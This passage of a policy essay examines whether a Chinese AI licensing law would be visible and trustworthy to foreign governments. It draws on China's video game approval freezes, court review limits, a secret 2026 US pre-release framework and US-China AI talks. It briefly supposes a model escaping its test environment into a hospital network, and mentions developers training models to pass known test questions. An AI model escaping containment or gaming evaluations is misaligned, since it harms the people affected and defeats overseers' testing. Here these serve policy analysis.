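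Courts have nonetheless become more useful to people who sue the government. The legal scholar He Haibo found that after China amended its Administrative Litigation Law in 2014, courts accepted many more first-instance cases and plaintiffs won slightly more often. The law forbids agencies to obstruct courts from accepting cases and requires the head of a sued agency to appear in court or send an employee, according to the translation in Registration China's *The Administrative Litigation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, reports in *The Rise of China's Judiciary and Its Limits* that plaintiffs' success rate rose between 2014 and 2020 and that courts became more willing to explain their rulings.

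These gains would help an AI developer less than they help a shopkeeper challenging a county bureau. A company can challenge a particular decision but not the general rule behind it, so it probably could not sue over the contents of the negative list. Courts examine whether a decision was lawful and generally let the agency judge whether it was wise. SCCEI notes that political cases remain largely off limits, and courts do not review the Party's actions because it is officially not part of the government.

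A study of more than 238,000 judgments from 2015 to 2019 suggests that court reform has limited reach. Ma, Cheng and He compared ordinary local courts with railway transport courts, which answer directly to provincial high courts and are therefore less exposed to local officials. The railway courts sided with citizens more often, but only at the lowest level of court. A suit against a central ministry starts one level higher, in an intermediate court. A developer refused a license by a national AI authority would also need judges who were independent of the central government, not just of local officials.

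### Two freezes on video games

China's licensing of online games is a good test of these arguments because the system has a long record and involves some of the same companies. Article 27 of the online publishing rules, which DigiChina hosts in translation, requires every online game to get approval from the provincial and then the national publishing regulator before release. The regulator's guide, translated in AppInChina's *Approval for Publishing Domestic Online Game Works*, cites a State Council regulation on publishing as the basis for this power and gives officials 80 working days to decide after accepting an application.

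China's game licensing system has stopped twice. Officials approved no new games for about nine months from 28 March 2018, according to ExchangeWire's *China's Government Ends 9-Month Freeze on New Game Approvals*. Marketing-Interactive cites a Reuters report that the freeze was part of the government's reorganisation of its media regulators. At the end of August, eight ministries announced that they would limit the number of games as part of a plan to protect children's eyesight (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018). A company waiting for a licence could therefore have attributed the delay to either the reorganisation or a permanent change of policy.

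Approvals resumed in late December with 80 titles. None came from Tencent or NetEase, the two largest companies, according to Caixin's *China Approves 80 New Game Titles After Lifting 9-Month Freeze* (2018). In February 2019, even specialists could not tell whether the licensing system was running. An unnamed executive said that officials had stopped again to clear the backlog. GamesIndustry.biz's *Chinese government freezes game approvals again* first reported this as a new freeze and then added a comment disputing it.

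The second freeze on game approvals began without an announcement, and Marketing-Interactive reported that the government neither explained nor officially acknowledged it. The regulator approved 86 games in June 2021 and 87 on 22 July, according to ABS-CBN News' *China's regulators said to slow OK of new online games*. It then approved none until April 2022, when it approved 45. Approvals of foreign games resumed only in December 2022.

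The annual totals below come from App2Top for 2018 to 2024 and from Outlook Respawn for 2025.

| Year | Games approved | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,095 | Late March to late December |
| 2019 | 1,570 | A disputed pause in February |
| 2020 | 1,411 | None reported |
| 2021 | 755 | After 22 July |
| 2022 | 512 | Until April; until December for foreign games |
| 2023 | 1,075 | None reported |
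| 2024 | 1,416 | None reported |
| 2025 | 1,771 | None reported |

Nearly all of the 2018 approvals came in the first three months, so the annual total understates how far the monthly rate fell, from almost 700 in those months to about 130 in 2019. The system was much tighter after the first freeze, although nobody had amended the licensing requirement. Approvals have since recovered, and Digital Policy Alert records that the regulator approved 177 domestic games in January 2026 alone.

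The freezes hurt large companies, though they survived. Chen (2019) reported in *Tencent Profit Plummets After China's Gaming-Approval Freeze* that Tencent's profit fell by 32% in the last quarter of 2018, partly because of write-downs on its investments. The company later went 18 months without a licence for a new game, until November 2022, seven months after the second freeze ended, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Chinese tech giant Tencent granted first video game licence in 18 months* (2022).

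Smaller companies had less to fall back on. South China Morning Post's *China's gaming freeze in 2018 hits small-time developers hard* reports that Feiyu, a developer in Xiamen, lost 37% of its revenue in 2018. About 14,000 game-related firms closed during the second freeze, according to *China gaming firms toe the line paving the way to end licence freeze* (2022), a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail. That count includes advertisers and merchandise sellers, and GamesIndustry.biz's *China ends nine-month freeze on game approvals* notes that the freeze was not the only cause.

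### What the legal basis was worth

An application accepted just after the July 2021 batch would have waited about twice the 80 working days in the guide, so the deadline did not force a decision. No company seems to have sued publicly over a stalled or refused game, though a small case could easily have gone unnoticed. Reuters' sources attributed the end of the freeze to changes companies had made and to the government's concern about jobs.

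But the freezes may have had some basis in law. Under the guide, a game can be approved only if it fits the state's planning of the "total, structure and layout" of the industry. Officials who wanted fewer games could argue that this condition let them approve none for a while. Article 24 of the publishing rules also bans ten kinds of content, including anything that harms the nation's honour or upsets social order, which gave officials grounds for refusing individual titles.

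The industry also had few detailed rules. After the 2018 reorganisation, the government repealed its rules on running online games without replacing them, and the regulator proposed new ones only in December 2023. The law firm Han Kun called the period after the repeal an era "without a constitution" for the industry. Game companies therefore had a licence with a legal basis, but the licence had an open-ended condition and there were no dedicated rules on operating a game. An AI statute that left its criteria to a later list could produce the same combination.

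### How far AI resembles games

The government has much more to lose from a freeze on AI than from one on games, which state media once called "spiritual opium". It treats AI as a strategic industry and invests in it, and nine months without a new Chinese model would give American companies a long lead. The CAC has accepted generative AI filings throughout 2026, with no sign of a general halt.

A freeze on approvals would probably hurt AI developers sooner than it hurt game companies. During the 2018 freeze, game companies kept earning money from games already approved. A chatbot could keep running too, but its model would be out of date within months, and under the Model AI Law a major upgrade could require a new application. Game studios could also keep developing new titles while they waited, and some released theirs abroad, whereas a laboratory that needed a licence to begin research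 would have to leave its chips idle.

A freeze on frontier licences would also be harder to detect than a freeze on game approvals. When a regulator that approves more than 80 games a month stops, the whole industry notices. If an AI authority decided only a dozen applications a year, a quarter without decisions could mean that nobody had applied, that tests were taking a long time or that somebody senior had ordered a halt.

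Officials might have good reason to stop issuing licences after a serious accident. Legislators could give the authority an express power to suspend all licensing decisions in an emergency, provided it publishes the order with its reasons and an end date. Companies would still lose time, but they would know what was happening, unlike game developers in 2021.

### Whether officials would give up informal tools

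The second game freeze suggests that officials would combine licensing with informal pressure. On 8 September 2021, seven weeks after the last approvals, officials summoned Tencent, NetEase and other companies to a meeting about new limits on children's playing time. Caixin's *Tencent, NetEase Summoned Over New Gaming Rules for Kids* (2021) reported that the Party's Publicity Department and the publishing regulator held the meeting. The CAC also attended, and Xinhua's account in China Daily, *Chinese authorities summon online game companies, platforms for talks* (2021), lists it under its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The CAC, which handles AI filings, can thus act as a state body or as a Party office, and courts do not review the Party.

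BNN Bloomberg (2021) noted that the South China Morning Post first reported that officials had frozen game approvals, then corrected this to a slowdown. Investors had to guess which it was. Caixin's *Tencent, NetEase Shares Lose $60 Billion Amid Gaming Crackdown* (2021) reported that Tencent's shares fell 8.5% in a day and NetEase's fell 11%.

Two of Reuters' sources said that companies could still submit games during the freeze, and that officials regularly told them to change the content or the way a game made money. Studios had reason to follow this advice, since they could expect to wait longer for a licence if they ignored it. An AI authority could put the same pressure on developers while their applications were pending. The Model AI Law would also let it summon companies that already held a licence.

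Export policy offers a more hopeful precedent. In 2026, officials moved from private meetings on AI exports to a published draft list when they wanted to control a whole class of transactions, which would have been hard to do by contacting each exporter. A licence may therefore replace informal tools for routine decisions, while officials keep using those tools for urgent or politically sensitive ones.

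Vague rules also save officials work, because companies police themselves. One studio told Reuters that Tencent, a major shareholder, had asked it to remove English words from a game, avoid the colour red and drop words such as "death". The studio also delayed its launch abroad, for fear of seeming to evade Chinese rules. The colour red is not among the ten kinds of banned content, so the companies were guessing cautiously at what officials might dislike.

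That kind of caution would do little for frontier safety. A developer that is unsure how officials will judge political content can add more filters. But if it is unsure whether evidence of hacking ability would lead to a refusal, it may not run the test. A regulator that wants honest results has to make clear in advance how it will respond to a bad one.

Vagueness is sometimes deliberate, and it does not always make companies cautious. For two decades Chinese internet companies raised foreign money through offshore structures that sidestepped limits on foreign investment. The government neither approved nor banned these structures. A 2015 draft of the Foreign Investment Law would have tightened control over them, but the final law of 2019 did not mention them, and Angela Zhang reports that many investors took the omission as a sign of tolerance. Companies interpret a gap in the law according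 to what they think the leadership wants, and that can change faster than a statute.

Unpredictable licensing can also lead companies to disobey the state. In a case from 2023 and 2024, Xiamen's cultural market inspectors caught a company running two unlicensed games under the approval numbers of other games. The inspectors blamed the practice on the sharp tightening of approvals, because new games could not get numbers while owners of old games that nobody played had numbers to rent out. Chen and Jiang's *Research on the Loopholes in the Supervision System of Online Game's Version Number* reports that large companies instead operated unapproved games as "open beta tests". An AI developer waiting for a licence might similarly call a public launch a trial, or release a new model under the name of a licensed one.

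## Would other governments be able to see and trust it?

Other governments may want to read the rule, confirm that Chinese officials apply it, or check that a particular laboratory complies. A published statute would only let them read the rule. If a Chinese developer released a new model under the name of a licensed one, a foreign official who looked up the name would find a valid licence and might suspect nothing.

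*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction when it compares the AI policies of seven countries and the EU. It scores what official documents provide, ties each score to a specific provision, and does not treat a written commitment as proof that anyone complies. It also points out that a statute can create a duty but leave its operation to later rules. The Model AI Law would do this, so foreign readers could not tell whether frontier models needed a licence until officials published the negative list.

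### What each kind of disclosure would show

| Measure | Can outsiders read the rule? | Can they see it applied? | Can they check a laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published statute and negative list | Yes | No | No |
| Public register of licences | No | Approvals only | No |
| Published refusals, with reasons | They learn how officials interpret it | Yes | No, though the reasons may describe test results |
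| Foreign inspection | No | Only at the sites inspected | Yes, for the sites and models inspected |

Article 40 of China's Administrative Licensing Law already requires officials to publish their decisions to grant licences and lets the public consult them. The law has no matching article for refusals. Article 5 generally makes licensing results public, with exceptions for state secrets, business secrets and personal privacy. Officials who refused to license a frontier model on security grounds could easily rely on one of these exceptions.

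Outsiders would learn the most about how strict the system was from its refusals. If a register listed 12 licences and no refusals, nobody abroad could tell whether the authority was careful or approved everything. The CAC's list of 1,245 filed services already has this weakness. A licensing authority could publish a short summary of each refusal without naming the company, explaining, for example, that the model had helped an amateur break into a power company's network.

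Foreign inspection would require a separate agreement, since the scholars' drafts leave inspection to Chinese regulators and the auditors they commission. Inspectors would have to confirm that the model running on a laboratory's servers was the one described in its licence, and then repeat some of the safety tests. No developer would willingly give a rival country a copy of its weights, so the inspectors could bring their own test questions and watch the model answer them on the developer's machines. They would still see only the laboratories China had declared.

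Foreign governments can already test the open-weight models that Chinese companies release, because anyone can download them. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments from mid-2026, one by a US government centre, that put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. A government could also download a licensed open-weight model and test whether it would help write malware. But it could not test a model that a company was using only internally, and would have to rely on what China chose to disclose about it.

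### Why a statute might make a promise more credible

If China promised other governments that it would block the release of any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, it would currently be hard to tell which agency was responsible for keeping that promise. The CAC's filing tests mainly concern content and data, and the commerce ministry's proposed controls concern exports.

A licensing statute could name one authority and require it to refuse to license such models. A treaty could then cite that duty by article number, and foreign diplomats would know which authority to contact. To drop the duty later, China's legislature would have to amend the law in public.

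Angela Zhang argues that a national law is more credible evidence of policy than one agency's statement. Her point applies to foreign governments as well as to developers.

Foreigners might also find a statute easier to interpret if its structure were familiar. In DigiChina's 2023 forum, Jason Zhou saw some resemblance to the EU's AI Act in the Model AI Law's use of different rules for different risks. Governments with similar categories could compare the duties in their laws article by article, although similar wording would not guarantee similar enforcement.

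Foreign governments would probably notice quickly if China repealed an AI licence, judging by a legislative session in November 2026. On 6 November, the Standing Committee adopted several laws and amended 15 others through a single decision, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). President Xi Jinping signed the orders to promulgate them, and the state news agency reported the votes the same day. But the Standing Committee could also repeal the licence without much difficulty, since it can amend 15 laws in one vote.

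### Why foreign governments might still not trust it

The leadership can also get around a law by having parts of it suspended. Article 13 of the Legislation Law (2015 text) lets the NPC or its Standing Committee do this in particular places for a limited time, if reform and development require it. The legislature would have to make that decision formally, so outsiders could still learn of it.

The greater danger is that officials would stop applying the law without changing its text, as the video game regulator did when it froze approvals in 2021. An AI authority could instead approve every application after an instruction from senior leaders. Foreign governments would see a steady flow of new licences and might conclude that the system was working.

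If Chinese courts follow shifts in policy, as Angela Zhang describes, a foreign government could not count on them to hold the AI authority to its statutory duties. A law is good evidence of what the leadership agreed on when it was passed, but weaker evidence of what officials will do when the leadership's interests change.

Military and secret projects are another gap. The Scholars' Draft excludes military AI, and an official draft probably would too, although military systems may be the ones that worry a rival government most. If a military laboratory trained a model to attack foreign power grids, the project would not appear in a civilian register, and leaving it out would be legal.

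Even for a civilian model, a licence would prove only that an official had given permission, since the Model AI Law sets no test for the model itself. To judge whether the model was safe, foreign governments would need to know which tests it had undergone, who had run them and what result would have led officials to refuse a licence.

A statute would therefore add more credibility to a promise about commercial releases than to one about military strength. The leadership has its own reasons to keep dangerous commercial models away from criminals, and outsiders can test those models after release. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular talks could help foreign officials learn how Chinese regulators use their discretion, which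 they could not learn from the statute.

### How visible the American system is

A democracy can also hide its rules on frontier models, as the United States showed in 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

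The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developers and the government would choose together. Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In June the law and policy journal Just Security published an argument that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement unless an existing or new statute authorized it.

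Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the department had apparently acted on a report from Amazon about a way around a model's safeguards. The department had no agreed threshold for what made a model too dangerous to release. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration agreed to a broad launch in July.

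Adam Conner described these events in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He argued that together they amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. His reason was that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre is a liberal think tank and a critic of the administration, but Transformer had also called the result the worst form of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after release. The CAC's filing system raises the same problem, since companies cannot safely ignore it, whatever its legal label.

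The administration finished the framework by 1 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would get the details. American allies did not know what it said, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article of 13 October, reported that outsiders also did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

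Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government agreed in September to a narrower request but then declined to produce the key documents.

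The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes in detail. The government withheld all 60 pages it had found:

- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government identified as its record on the framework's legal authority
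- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the partners cleared for early access to a covered model

The government argued, among other things, that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and reveal confidential business information. The earliest of the 28 messages on its list of withheld records is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before officials finished the framework. Officials were evidently clearing partners for early access before they had a completed procedure.

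Testing agreements that predate this framework gave a federal standards agency access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency either.

### Regime or form of rule?

In 2026, American rules on frontier models were easier for other governments to see than Chinese rules in some respects and harder in others. This suggests that how visible rules are does not depend mainly on the type of regime.

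| What an outsider might look for | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Public for AI filings; a public draft for exports | A public order; a secret framework |
| The threshold for frontier models | Public figures in the draft export list | Classified |
| Approvals | A list of filed AI services every two months | No official list; the names of cleared partners withheld |
| Refusals | Not published | No official list; the action against Anthropic became public |
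| Ways to force disclosure | None used successfully in the cases above | A lawsuit that produced a list of records but not the framework |

Both governments changed how open they were within a few months. China discussed export limits with companies in private in June and July, then published a draft list in October. The United States published its order in June, then kept the framework secret. Neither country's type of regime changed, so the difference came from the form of policy that officials chose. A catalogue has to be public because thousands of exporters must follow it, whereas officials can explain a framework to a handful of laboratories in a meeting.

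Once officials had chosen secrecy, the type of regime mattered more to what outsiders could learn or challenge. OpenAI announced that the government had asked for the limited launch, and its chief executive publicly called this "bad news". Protect Democracy used a statute and a court to get at least a description of the hidden records within three months of its request. In China, reports on the private export talks relied on unnamed sources, and no game company is known to have sued over an unexplained freeze.

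Evidence from two countries in one year cannot settle the question, but it suggests that a Chinese licensing statute could make the rule as visible as an American one. It gives less reason to expect that outsiders could find out how officials applied the rule.

A published threshold could still be a poor one. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that any trigger, whether a public number or a classified assessment, should serve only as a first screen before tests for dangerous capabilities. Governments have good reason to keep some of those tests secret, because developers could train a model to pass questions they had already seen. If China added hacking or biological weapons to its licensing tests, it could publish the subjects and the consequences of failing, keep the questions secret, and share more with foreign officials in confidence.

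### The dialogue and the incident channel

The US-China talks are the most obvious place to use a legible licence. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reports that, according to China's account of the talks, Xi told Trump the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

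China's official list of outcomes, printed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has one item on AI. The two countries agreed to set up an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes this alongside the White House's version, which has the same substance but uses Trump's term "super intelligence" instead of AI.

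These texts commit the governments to talk and to build a channel. They do not require either country to license, test or disclose a model, or even to call the other after an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* on Trump's visit to Beijing in May had already called the promise of newly announced channels uncertain.

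A licensing law could help make the channel useful. Suppose a Chinese model escaped from its test environment and entered an American hospital's network. The Chinese official who took the call would need to know which laboratory ran the model and have the power to stop it. Under the Model AI Law, the national authority would have a licensed developer's application and could order a suspension. The present rules may leave the CAC with no file on a model that a company uses only internally.

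The governments would also need a shared definition of an incident. China's non-binding guidelines of September 2025 already sort AI security incidents into four levels of severity, and the two sides could agree to notify each other of incidents at the highest level. The Scholars' Draft would require companies to report major safety incidents to the regulator, but a separate agreement would be needed to make the regulator notify other governments.

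The United States would need an equivalent. If American officials classify both the threshold and the list of covered models, China has little reason to publish more than it must. The two governments could exchange their lists in confidence, as long as neither needed to show the public that the other was complying.

### The "joint guardrails" from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that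 this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

There is therefore no published duty that a licence could enforce. The governments could make a guardrail checkable by writing down what they would prevent, such as the release of a model that lets an amateur produce a working cyberattack. China could then put such models on a negative list and the United States could adopt a matching rule, so that each could look for cases where the other had refused a model. But a civilian licence would not suit Bessent's version, which concerns how armed forces use AI, not which models companies may build or sell.

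### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's own international project is the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Standing Committee ratified it on 6 November, at the session that amended the 15 laws. The government had not yet published a draft of the domestic AI law.

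Xinhua's summary of the agreement lists only aims. The organisation is to promote cooperation and global governance and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. It will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and take a "people-centered approach". Neither the summary nor the People's Daily report on ratification mentions a duty to license models, report incidents or admit inspectors.

The organisation could still interest governments other than Washington in Chinese licences. Many countries are more likely to use Chinese models than to build their own, and they cannot easily repeat a full set of safety tests. If Indonesian hospitals wanted to adopt a Chinese model, their government could ask to see the assessment behind the model's licence. Under the Model AI Law, anyone with doubts about a listed activity, perhaps including a foreign embassy, could ask the authority for an explanation. The draft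 does not specify how full the answer must be, so members of the organisation could agree on a standard summary listing the model version, the tests, who ran them and the results.
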